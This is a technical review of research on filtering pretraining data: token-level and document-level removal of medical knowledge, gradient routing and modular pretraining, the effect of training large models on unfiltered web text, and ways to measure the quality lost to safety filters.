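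*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests an alternative to filtering, which involves a trade-off between missing some dangerous text and deleting some useful text. The researchers reserved part of a network for the unwanted subject during training and erased that part afterwards. They used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. At equal loss on the text they wanted to keep, the method raised the loss on biology more than filtering did, even when the text to keep came from closely related subjects. It was also less affected by wrongly labelled documents than filtering was.

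Rathi and Radford instead used a finer filter that deleted individual tokens. But finer filters may not be enough, because some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly, as Anthropic later acknowledged.

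## Removing single tokens instead of whole documents, 2026

Document filters delete harmless text along with the text they target, and they miss scattered passages on the target subject in documents mostly about something else. Rathi and Radford tried to avoid both problems by filtering single tokens. They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value. They chose it because even their largest models did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary web text, so a filter would have had little medical knowledge to remove.

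The definition of medicine covered symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology, virology and immunology. It left out psychiatry, epidemiology and general biology, so the filter had to separate medicine from closely related subjects.

### Masking a token or hiding it

The classifier might flag "insert the catheter" in the sentence "Anna will insert the catheter before lunch". If each word is one token, ordinary training would add up the losses on all seven words.

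Loss masking, which Wang and colleagues used on toxic sentences, leaves the text as it is but drops the flagged words from the sum:

loss = −[ln p(Anna) + ln p(will) + ln p(before) + ln p(lunch)],

where each probability depends on all the words before it. The model gets no training in writing "catheter" after "insert the". But it reads the whole phrase when it predicts "before", so the context stays coherent.

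Removal uses the same sum and also replaces each flagged word with a marker that means "hidden". The model's input is then "Anna will", three identical markers, and "before lunch". The input contains none of the medical words, but the model has to predict "before" without any text describing what Anna will do.

A model trained with masking can still learn unwanted knowledge. If the classifier flags only "diabetics" in "diabetics should eat less sugar", the model can still learn to connect "diabetics" with "sugar". *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) found a similar limit in a study of corrupted training text. When the researchers had replaced words in a predictable way, masking the loss on the replacements repaired none of the damage, because the model still used them as context for later predictions. Labelling the replacements as unreliable repaired about 40% of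 the damage.

Token removal was also the hardest to reverse by retraining. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's representations of a subject. The model trained with masking needed 3 times as many as the RMU model, and the one trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many.

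### Why finer filters lose less harmless text

Medical words are spread thinly through the corpus. According to the token classifier, about 23% of documents contain none, 40% contain a few, and 37% are more than one-tenth medical. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and half of the tokens in those were medical. A document filter therefore deletes about as much non-medical text as medical text, and leaves the medical words in the documents it keeps. A stricter threshold would remove more of these words, but only by deleting documents that are mostly about something else.

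This explains why token filtering harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did when both had the same loss on medicine. That comparison comes from the threshold sweep described at the start, which used models with 521 million parameters.

The test may make token filtering look somewhat better than it is. Rathi and Radford cleaned the test papers with the labelling procedure that produced the token classifier's training examples, cutting words that seemed to belong to the wrong subject. If the procedure mistakes a biology term for a medical one, the filter removes it from the training data, and the test doesn't measure the resulting loss because the term is also missing from the test papers.

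### A 7,000-fold slowdown

Effective compute is the training compute with which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss as the filtered one. To estimate it, Rathi and Radford plotted the unfiltered models' loss against their training compute, on logarithmic scales, and looked up where the curve reached the filtered model's loss. The slowdown is

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / effective compute.

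For the largest model, the slowdown on medicine was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size. Filtered models' loss on medicine improves more slowly with extra compute than that of unfiltered models.

These ratios make differences in loss look very large. If loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −α, then

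slowdown = (loss with filter / loss without filter)^(1/α).

If α is 0.05, a value chosen only as an example, a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a 56% higher loss, and a 30-fold slowdown to a 19% higher loss. By the same arithmetic, a rise of only 1% in the loss on text the developer wants to keep would be equivalent to wasting about 18% of the training compute.

The figure of 7,000 also seems to depend on extending the curve beyond the models in the series. Under the training recipe, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so an unfiltered model with one 7,000th of the compute would have about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the series had 61 million. The slowdown is clearly very large, but its exact size is uncertain.

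Loss on medical papers is also an imperfect measure of medical knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the token-removal experiment with models of up to 1.03 billion parameters. They then trained their filtered 521-million-parameter model on about 180,000 tokens of medical papers, which brought its loss on such papers down to the unfiltered model's. But its loss on the correct answers to medical questions was still 2.34 nats per token above the unfiltered model's, compared with 2.64 before. The model had probably learned the style of medical papers much faster than it learned medicine.

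Rathi and Radford's other tests suggest that the filtered models lacked the knowledge. They scored around chance on two medical exams. On health questions that people commonly search for, a judge model rated the token-filtered models' answers 10 to 20 times lower for correctness than the unfiltered model's. The unfiltered model named contaminated food when asked how adults usually get botulism, while the one trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media.

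### What token filtering costs on other text

Rathi and Radford found no noticeable decline on the benchmarks for retained knowledge, which were parts of MMLU covering biology, other sciences and non-scientific subjects. However, they describe a small drop in biology in the caption for the same results. General instruction following also got very slightly worse, though that comparison used one random seed. They plot the loss on retained text but give no numbers for it.

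Glarou and Jaggi's token filter hid 15% of all tokens, or 20% for the largest model, and their document filter deleted documents containing 20% of all tokens. The table shows the change in loss compared with an unfiltered model, in nats per token. General text means web pages that the document filter would keep. The other columns show the change in loss on the correct answers to exam questions.

| Parameters | General text: document filter | General text: token filter | Biology answers: document filter | Biology answers: token filter | Medical answers: document filter | Medical answers: token filter |
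|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | −0.03 | +0.02 | +0.49 | +0.80 | +1.39 | +2.39 |
| 224 million | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.30 | +0.61 | +1.24 | +2.47 |
| 521 million | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.40 | +0.72 | +1.37 | +2.61 |
| 1.03 billion | −0.02 | +0.06 | +0.44 | +1.01 | +1.27 | +3.04 |

Token filtering raised the loss on general text by 0.02 to 0.06 nats, well below the 0.17 nats that DeepMind's strictest toxicity filter added on the least toxic text. Document filtering lowered the loss on general text slightly, even though more than half of the documents it deleted were not medical. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so other web pages replaced the deleted ones. A hidden token still takes up a position in the training text, but the model learns nothing from it. Document filtering may therefore be better for general text when a developer has plenty of it, and token filtering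 may be more useful when text is scarce.

The token filter was also stricter than it had to be. Its classifier had its highest F1 score when it hid 9.2% of tokens, so a setting of 15% or 20% probably hid many harmless ones.

Filtering harmed performance on biology much more than on general text. Token filtering raised the loss on biology answers by 0.61 to 1.01 nats per token, even though the multiple-choice results showed almost no harm. A model can assign a much lower probability to the right answer and still rank it above the wrong ones. Token filtering did more damage to medicine than document filtering did, but the damage to biology rose in proportion. With both methods, it was between a quarter and a third of the damage to medicine, so these figures don't show any advantage for token filtering either. However, the biology test has only 454 questions, and each model comes from a single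 pretraining run.

Glarou and Jaggi also tested a use for the deleted documents. After every 50 training steps on the filtered data, they took one step that raised the loss on the most clearly medical documents. This resembles the unlikelihood training that Korbak and colleagues used and adds about 2% to the compute. At 1.03 billion parameters, it raised the loss on general text by 0.01 nats and on biology answers by 0.59. Both increases were smaller than with token filtering. Undoing the effect took 2.09 million tokens of medical papers, compared with 0.23 million for token filtering and 0.10 million for document filtering. That is still only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, so none of these methods would stop someone with the model and a collection of medical papers from improving its predictions of such text.

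### Learning to refuse an unfamiliar subject

Li and colleagues had concluded that a model needs toxic examples in its pretraining data to become easy to detoxify. If the same were true of dangerous knowledge, filtering out that knowledge would make it harder to train a model to refuse questions about it.

Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions and answer general instructions normally, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of general instructions. The model trained with masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused general instructions almost as often as health questions.

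The improvement therefore came from one kind of filtering. Rathi and Radford think removal makes the task easier because the model only has to distinguish words it was trained on from words it wasn't. This doesn't work for insults, which consist mostly of common words that also appear in harmless text. Li and colleagues could be right about toxicity even if a model can learn to refuse questions on a specialised subject without bad examples.

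A further test supports this explanation. Simple probes distinguished medical from non-medical text almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as the models grew. But in models with 61 million parameters, filtering made it harder to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. Developers would probably have difficulty training a filtered model to discuss one branch of a removed subject and refuse another.

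The general instructions are also an easy control, since few of them are likely to resemble medical questions. Harmless biology questions would be a harder test of whether the model refuses too much.

### Label errors and the cost of the classifier

People rarely label text word by word, so Rathi and Radford generated labels with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's activations down into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. They picked 600 medical features from Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it activated one and stood next to a token already labelled medical. Under the second rule, whole phrases such as "insert the catheter" can count as medical, not just the word "catheter".

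Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so a small classifier was trained on these labels instead. It combines two language models with 224 million parameters each, one reading forwards and the other backwards, because a token's meaning may depend on the words after it. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for one built on ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters.

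The paper describes the compute needed to run the classifier as a small fraction of pretraining compute. By the usual rule of thumb, processing a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it. Running the classifier would then take less than a tenth as much compute as training the 1.8-billion-parameter model, and training the classifier's two language models would add roughly another tenth. For a model with 100 billion parameters, running the classifier would take less than 0.2% of the training compute.

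Even the best classifier disagreed with the feature-based labels on 11% of tokens. To see how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of its decisions and trained new models on the resulting data. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, but further increases did less harm. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when it was delayed until 40% of the way through training.

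A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold, so that it removes nearly all the medical text and a good deal of harmless text. Larger models were less affected by this because they learned more from the remaining harmless text. But lower thresholds still worsened performance in all cases, so compensating for a poor classifier this way reduces the model's general quality.

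Token classifiers have a practical advantage when good labels are scarce. A token classifier trained on document labels was only slightly worse than one trained on token labels. When a weak classifier supplied the training labels, a larger token classifier became more accurate than the weak one, but a larger document classifier became less accurate.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

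Gradient routing is meant to make label errors less harmful by controlling where a network stores what it learns. Cloud and colleagues introduced it in *Gradient Routing* (2024). The method blocks some of the parameter updates for each piece of training text, so that text on an unwanted subject changes only a chosen part of the network. The developer deletes that part after training.

The Wikipedia experiment in *Beyond Data Filtering* used a version of this in a model with 254 million parameters. In each layer, the researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units for biology. Articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved part. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched that part off so the rest of the network learned to work without it. They trained on the remaining articles in the ordinary way.

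Once the reserved part has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject. The researchers measured this in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. With the reserved part deleted, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

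In the Wikipedia model, the method raised the loss on general topics as much as cutting training compute by 5% would have (the paper also gives 6%). Filtering slightly lowered this loss, since the model spent the freed compute on other articles. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the method led to a higher loss than a filter that removed only biology, but a lower loss than one that removed those subjects too. The method's better trade-off, described earlier, is partly due to comparing its finished model with filtered models from earlier in their training, when their general loss was just as high. A developer who cares mainly about general quality would still choose the filter.

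Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each restricted subject its own small add-on module and trained models with up to 5 billion parameters. They report effective compute as a fraction of the compute an unfiltered model used, so 1 means no loss. In a test on children's stories, this fraction was 0.94 with modules and 0.96 with filtering on the unrestricted topics. An 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp predicted general text nearly as well as an unfiltered model.

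When half the training text was unlabeled, the score on the restricted subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering, where lower is better. With complete labels, the two methods removed knowledge about equally well. Modules also let a developer serve different users from one training run by switching virology on for a vaccine laboratory and off for everyone else. Filtering would require a separate training run for each combination of subjects. Roland and colleagues did not test whether the separation survives post-training, which could spread the restricted knowledge into the rest of the network.

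*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge that a model has already learned into parts of the model that a developer can remove. It uses mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Further training on hazardous text updates only a designated group of experts, while training on general text updates only the original experts, with the designated group switched off. The original experts gradually lose the hazardous knowledge because the general text no longer reinforces it. The parameters that all tokens share stay frozen throughout, so any hazardous knowledge stored there would remain after the developer removed the designated experts.

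## Whether large training runs are better off with no filter, 2026

Deleting a document does little harm if the developer has another to replace it. Very large training runs may run out of replacements, and then even poor text can be worth keeping. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto at Stanford University tested this on samples of the web. Given enough training, their larger models predicted good English text best when they had learned from the whole sample. The filters they tested remove low-quality text, so the result is weaker evidence about filters for harmful content than the title might suggest.

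### The best loss a body of text allows

Researchers usually compare filters at a fixed training budget. If the budget pays for 10 billion tokens, every token of junk takes the place of a token of good text, and removing junk helps. Mohri and colleagues instead compared the best loss a dataset D allows when compute is unlimited:

L*(D) = minimum over M and N of loss(D, M, N),

where M is the number of parameters and N is the amount of training. Since D is fixed, a model that has read all of it can only read it again. Junk then no longer displaces good text, because the model can read both as often as is useful. What matters is whether the documents a filter would delete can still teach the model anything.

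A filtered dataset is a subset of the unfiltered one, so a training method that could ignore bad documents would never do worse with the unfiltered data. Ordinary pretraining can't ignore them, so only an experiment can show whether skipping the filter produces a better model.

### Where the curves cross

The pool was a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Mohri and colleagues made five filtered versions of the sample.

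| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop words | pages with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| repetition | pages without much repeated text | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | pages a classifier recognises as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | pages that pass these three and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
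| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that also pass deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models of several sizes on each version for many different lengths of time. For each model they tuned weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and so limits memorisation. The loss is an average over three datasets: C4, a collection of educational web pages, and a collection of machine-written texts. All three are cleaner than Common Crawl, so this average ought to favour the filtered data.

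After 100 billion training tokens, or about 150 passes through the unfiltered pool, the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, still had a higher loss than the same model trained on four of the five filtered versions, and it showed no sign of catching up. From 330 million parameters upwards, the pool gave the lowest loss after enough training, and it did so sooner for larger models. The lowest loss overall was 3.37 nats, from a model with a billion parameters trained on the pool, and loss was still falling with model size. When Mohri and colleagues ranked all the runs by compute, the pool went from the worst of the six datasets at small compute budgets to the best at large ones.

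The strictest filter left very little text, which could have explained its poor results. Mohri and colleagues therefore gave it 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version had, and it still did worse than the pool and the looser filters. Results on three question-answering benchmarks showed roughly the same pattern but were much noisier.

### Random strings and shuffled words

Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the 670 million tokens to test how bad text must be before it does lasting damage. The first was random strings made from 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters. The second was more Common Crawl documents with their words shuffled, up to eight times the size of the original pool.

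Both kinds of junk harmed the 15-million-parameter model at every amount tested, and the harm shrank as models grew. At 330 million parameters, models given shuffled documents overtook the model trained on the pool alone after about 11 billion training tokens, except the one given eight times as much shuffled text as intact text, which was still behind at 100 billion tokens but improving. The model given twice as much shuffled text as intact text ended up better at predicting ordinary text than the model trained on the pool alone, even though only a third of its training tokens came from intact documents.

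A shuffled document still shows which words occur together. If "France" and "Paris" both appear in it, a model can learn that they are related. Random strings contain no such information, and they were mostly harmless rather than helpful, although a small amount (20%) slightly improved the loss.

Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that poor text may instead act mainly as a regulariser. A model trained many times on the same 670 million tokens begins to memorise them, and almost any additional text slows this down. In that case, good machine-written text might work better, and the experiment would not show that poor text is valuable for its content.

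### Larger pools and the forecast

A sample of 670 million tokens is tiny next to the full collection of 240 trillion. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison between the pool and RefinedWeb with pools of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. For each model size, they recorded how much training on the pool a model needed to beat the best loss it could reach on the filtered version.

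A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through the pool of 670 million tokens to beat the filter, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. A pool 15 times larger thus took about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes. The model with 80 million parameters beat the filter on the smallest pool, but the researchers projected that it never would on the largest.

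They extended these results to the full collection in two ways, assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes through the pool. Both methods predicted that the unfiltered collection would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ operations.

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the two assumptions describe very different training runs. By the usual estimate, training takes 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so the first assumption implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained for 42 passes over the collection, and the second a model with about 170 trillion parameters trained for four. The forecast also extrapolates the measured trend to a pool 24,000 times larger than any in the experiments, and it covers only RefinedWeb, whereas a better filter would stay ahead of unfiltered data for longer.

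OpenAI used an estimated 10²⁷ operations, or slightly fewer, to train GPT-6 Astra, according to Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026). The forecast is about a thousand times higher. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take a little over four years.

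### Why large models can absorb junk, and when they can't

Mohri and colleagues suspect that a large network can process bad text in components that don't interfere with those for good text, while a small network has no room to keep them apart. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model of rank r, which can represent at most r independent patterns. Its training data comes from several tasks whose inputs never overlap, with one pattern per task. The smallest average squared error it can reach is

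σ²(r+1) + σ²(r+2) + … + noise,

where σ(1), σ(2) and so on are the strengths of the patterns in the training data, from strongest to weakest. Suppose 13% of the data is good text and 87% is junk, and each follows one pattern, unrelated to the other and equally clear. The squared strengths are then 0.13 and 0.87. A model of rank 1 learns the junk, which is more common, and fails on the good text. A model of rank 2 learns both, so a filter that rescues the smaller model makes no difference to the larger one.

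This explains why junk text stops harming the model, but not why it would help. The proof assumes unlimited data, so the good text never runs out. It also assumes that the model can tell from the input which task it faces. That assumption fails at the first word of a document, because the model can't yet tell whether the words are shuffled. In the experiments, models trained with shuffled text did lose their advantage on the first token.

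False statements are a more serious exception. A model that often reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" will learn the wrong capital, however large it is. A second theoretical model deals with this case by treating a prediction as a vote among similar training examples. Let a be the share of votes for the right answer before filtering, t the share of right examples that the filter keeps, and w the share of wrong examples that it keeps. Filtering then lowers the loss on the right answer by

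−ln [a + (1 − a) × w/t].

The filter helps if it removes a larger share of the wrong examples than of the right ones, and does harm if it removes a smaller share.

To estimate how common false statements are, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for documents related to questions in four MMLU subjects and used GPT-5 mini to classify whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. College biology questions had an average of 2.67 supporting documents and 0.17 contradicting ones. The ratio was similar for astronomy and medical genetics, and they found no contradicting documents for world religions.

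If every biology document counts equally, the share of right documents, a, is 0.94, and a perfect filter would lower the loss by only 0.06 nats. A filter that kept 2% of the right documents and 5% of the wrong ones would raise the loss by 0.09 nats. But the search was brief and favoured subjects with rare keywords. False claims may be more common on topics where many people want to mislead, such as health remedies or politics.

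### How the best filter changes with the training budget

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) had found a similar reversal in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, which studied models that match images with captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs and a popular filter that kept 10% of them. When training covered 128 million examples, the model trained on filtered data scored 7.5 percentage points higher on average over 18 tasks. Beyond 450 million examples, when training had used each filtered pair about 35 times, the model trained on unfiltered data scored higher.

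They describe a model's error after n examples as

error = a × n^b + d,

where d is the error that no amount of data removes. The exponent b was −0.18 for the best tenth of the data and −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. Doubling the data therefore cuts the removable error by 12% in the first case and 7% in the second. But b moves towards zero each time the model sees the same data again. After about four passes, the best tenth taught the model less than the fourth-best tenth did on first reading. On one image benchmark, their curves favoured keeping the best 10% for budgets below 100 million examples, the best 20% up to 350 million, and the best 30% beyond that.

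These numbers don't apply to text, because training compares each image with many captions, so repetition works differently. Goyal and colleagues also expect the reversal to come much later in larger pools.

For language models, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, reached a conclusion more favourable to filters. Ten passes through DCLM-Baseline gave better benchmark scores than one pass through a version of RefinedWeb ten times its size. The result depended on tuning weight decay. For a model with 12.6 billion parameters, doubling the usual weight decay raised the score after ten passes from 0.489 to 0.523, on a scale that adjusts for guessing. Repetition still lowered the score, since a single pass through enough fresh DCLM-Baseline text gave 0.550.

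The two studies are compatible. Fang and colleagues used the same training budget for both datasets, which allowed only one pass through the larger one. Mohri and colleagues kept training for as long as it helped. Fang and colleagues themselves expect that when data is much scarcer than compute, a few passes through the loosely filtered dataset will probably beat many passes through the strictly filtered one.

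*Curió-Edu 7B* (2025) tested a filter for educational text on an existing model that learned a new language through further pretraining. With a budget of 20 billion tokens, the filter raised the overall score by 0.7 points. When the models could use all 100 billion available tokens, the filtered version fell behind by about the same amount. Differences this small could be noise. The paper also suggests that small models gain less from selective data, the opposite of what Mohri and colleagues found.

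A single figure for the harm a filter does, such as the effective compute it wastes, is therefore valid only for a particular compute budget and supply of text. Longpre and colleagues' quality filter improved question answering in models trained on about as many tokens as their corpus contained, a setting where filters tend to do well.

### Better benchmark scores without lower loss

Mohri and colleagues measured mainly loss, and a quality filter can improve benchmark scores without improving loss. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained models with 350 million parameters on web text that a classifier had picked for resembling a small high-quality collection. They always had enough text to train without repeating any. As the filters became stricter, accuracy on school science questions generally rose, but loss on the high-quality collection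 usually fell and then rose. With two of the collections, the strictest filters left this loss higher than no filter did.

The reason lies in how the classifier ranks documents. An ideal classifier's score increases with the ratio

p_high(x) / p_web(x),

the probability of document x in the high-quality collection divided by its probability on the web. Suppose one document is equally likely in both, and a second is a fifth as likely in the high-quality collection but a hundredth as likely on the web. The second has a ratio of 20 and the first a ratio of 1, so the filter prefers the second, although the first is more typical of the high-quality collection. The filter looks for text unlike the rest of the web.

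Nait Saada and colleagues sorted a high-quality collection into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, loss fell steadily on the top-scoring group and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring one. Accuracy on the benchmark rose because the top-scoring group was also the one that most resembled it.

A model trained on filtered data can therefore have a higher average loss than one trained on unfiltered data and still answer exam questions better. This weakens the case for no filter only somewhat, because benchmark scores in Mohri and colleagues' experiments followed roughly the same trends as losses. Aggressive filtering can also hurt benchmark scores. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) found that it reduced a GPT-like model's scores on a wide range of tasks, and suspected that selecting too strongly for high classifier scores had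 made the data worse.

### Why the result does not carry over to harmful content

The five filters in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* mostly remove pages in other languages, repetitive pages and pages with little running text. None targets insults, private data or weapons knowledge. They surely remove some undesirable content too, but Mohri and colleagues did not measure how much or test what their models wrote. When they discuss harmful data, they mean data that raises the loss, such as false statements.

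By that standard, accurate instructions for growing a dangerous virus are good data, because they are true and rare, and a large model that reads them will predict similar text better. If large models can learn something useful even from shuffled documents, they can presumably also learn more from whatever a leaky weapons filter lets through. This ability could make a filter against dangerous knowledge more important and harder to get right, even though it makes quality filters unnecessary for a large model.

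The filters also delete very different amounts of text. Even the loosest of the five deleted half the pool, while the strongest filter in *Deep Ignorance* deleted about 8% of its pretraining documents. As an illustration, if the part of the loss that depends on data is proportional to D^(−0.3), where D is the amount of text, deleting 87% of average text would raise that part by 84%, whereas deleting 8% would raise it by 2.5%. Mohri and colleagues didn't test such small deletions, and their experiments give no reason to expect more than a slight rise in average loss. However, average loss can rise only slightly even when a model loses its knowledge of a whole subject.

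A filter that raises the loss may still be worth using. L*(D) ranks datasets only by how well a model can predict text, so it measures how much a filter worsens prediction but not how the filter benefits the developer.

### Developers short of compute and developers short of data

A developer short of compute will usually run out of it before running out of filtered text. DCLM-Baseline has about 3.8 trillion tokens, so a developer training on one trillion never has to repeat any text and can replace each harmful document with a harmless one of similar quality. This was the case for Anthropic's paired models. Strict quality filters also make sense in this situation, and Mohri and colleagues agree that filtering remains important when compute is the bottleneck.

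If a developer has more compute than text, filtering out some of the text means repeating the rest more often. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 20 trillion tokens by the older rule of 20 per parameter, and developers now use many more. The filtered dataset DCLM-Baseline is too small to supply that many, even with several passes.

A developer with too little high-quality text for a long training run can loosen the quality filter. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) mixed a limited set of high-quality documents with ordinary web text and varied how selective the set was. The top 5% of documents worked best up to about 5 billion training tokens, and the top 10% worked best after that. By 30 billion tokens, loss on high-quality text was 2.33 nats with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%, which had been repeated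 too often. In their experiments on scarce languages and subjects, the scarce text could be repeated 15 to 20 times before it stopped helping, provided it was mixed with plenty of other text.

Developers can decide separately whether to filter for quality and whether to filter for harm. Going from DCLM-Baseline back to RefinedWeb gives a developer about six times as much text, far more than a narrow filter against weapons knowledge removes. The evidence for training on poor text therefore makes the loss from a harm filter easier to accept, provided the developer also runs that filter on the newly admitted pages. Mohri and colleagues trained only ordinary dense networks, without a harm filter or post-training, so the effect of a harm filter on a very large model trained on the same text dozens of times is still unknown.

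## How developers can weigh safer output against lost quality

A developer who tests a filter might find a drop in toxic outputs and a rise in loss of a few hundredths of a nat, but there is no fixed rate for converting one into the other. Lost quality can also be measured on several scales, and a decline that looks small on one may look large on another. How much lost quality is acceptable also depends on what the model is for and which other safeguards protect its users.

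### The same filter on different scales

Loss on ordinary text is the most direct measure of lost quality, but it is hard to interpret. DeepMind's strictest toxicity filter raised the loss on the least toxic text by 0.17 nats per token, and few people could say whether that is a lot. Developers can make such a number more concrete by estimating how large an unfiltered model with the same loss would be.

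Welbl and colleagues trained two unfiltered models, with 1.4 billion and 417 million parameters. Their losses on all of C4 were 2.37 and 2.62, a difference of 0.25. If loss changes in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, then

equivalent size = 1.4 billion × (0.417 / 1.4)^(rise in loss / 0.25).

The mildest filter raised the loss by 0.05, so the model trained with it was equivalent to an unfiltered one with about 1.1 billion parameters. The table gives this equivalent size, in billions of parameters, for all three filters and several kinds of test text. On Wikipedia, the losses of the two unfiltered models differ by 0.32 instead of 0.25.

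| Test text | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all of C4 | 1.10 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| C4, toxicity below 0.1 | 1.21 | 1.27 | 0.61 |
| C4, toxicity 0.1 to 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Wikipedia | 1.12 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

These are rough estimates from two points. Each doubling in size usually lowers the loss by less than the one before, so the table's values are probably somewhat too high where they lie between the two models' sizes. The values below 0.417 are extrapolations and are probably too low. Rounding in the published losses alone means the 0.61 could be anything from about 0.59 to 0.64. The paper also gives the unfiltered model's loss on C4 as both 2.40 and 2.37, a difference as large as the mildest filter's whole effect on the least toxic text.

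Even so, the measured loss depends heavily on the test text. The strictest filter reduced the model's effective size by more than half on the least toxic text and by about three quarters on C4 as a whole. Most of that difference comes from the middle group, about two fifths of C4, which the classifier rated as probably harmless. Testing only on the least toxic text therefore underestimates the loss on ordinary text. Extrapolating from LAMBADA accuracy in the same way gives an equivalent size of only about 0.15 billion parameters.

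Equivalent size also understates the computation needed to run the filtered model, which performs like a smaller model but takes as much computation as any other with 1.4 billion parameters. To return the loss on the least toxic text to 2.30, a developer would need a filtered model with about 3.2 billion parameters, assuming that filtered models improve with size at the same rate. Every answer would then take about 2.3 times as much computation. The output filter in the same study could take up to four times as much, but it stopped at the first acceptable text.

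Effective compute expresses the loss of quality as a share of the training budget. If the two unfiltered models trained on the same amount of text, their training compute was proportional to their size, and the strictest filter left 44% of the effective compute when measured on the least toxic text and 25% when measured on all of C4. These figures are useful for budgeting, but more training on the same filtered data won't teach a model about a subject that the data no longer covers.

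The score above chance, which Anthropic used for weapons knowledge, measures how much of a model's lead over guessing remains after filtering. It works for both harmful and harmless questions, so a developer can compare the two directly. But equal changes in score need not have equal consequences. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 90% of the time, so it completes the whole task 35% of the time. If a filter lowers its accuracy to 80% per step, the model loses only 15% of its lead over chance on a four-option test, but it completes the task 11% of the time. This makes the filter more useful if the task is building a weapon, but more harmful if the task is developing a vaccine.

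With a KL budget, the developer decides in advance how far the model may move from its original distribution, then looks for the safest model within that limit. The budget limits the total change but not how much of it falls on any one group. Welbl and colleagues cite an estimate that African-American English makes up 0.07% of the documents in C4. Deleting all of it would require a divergence of only 0.0007 nats per document. A budget just large enough to delete the documents rated more likely toxic than not would be 0.006 nats, about eight times what deleting the dialect requires.

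Average loss has the same weakness. If the loss on the dialect rose by one nat per token, the average over C4 would rise by less than a thousandth of a nat, assuming documents of typical length. Welbl and colleagues recommend measuring changes in loss separately for different topics and dialects, and testing separately for different types of toxicity.

### Whether higher loss means lower ability

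Most of these scales are based on loss, so their value depends on how well loss tracks what a model can do. In November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He thinks most methods for building modern AI use intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. If so, better prediction should mean a more capable model.

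Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to using loss as the basis for a limit on AI development, partly because it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

His published figures show how much capability can differ between models with similar pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) picks out two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢?* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese summary of the post, adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against about 0.902) but also a lower capability score (137 against 149).

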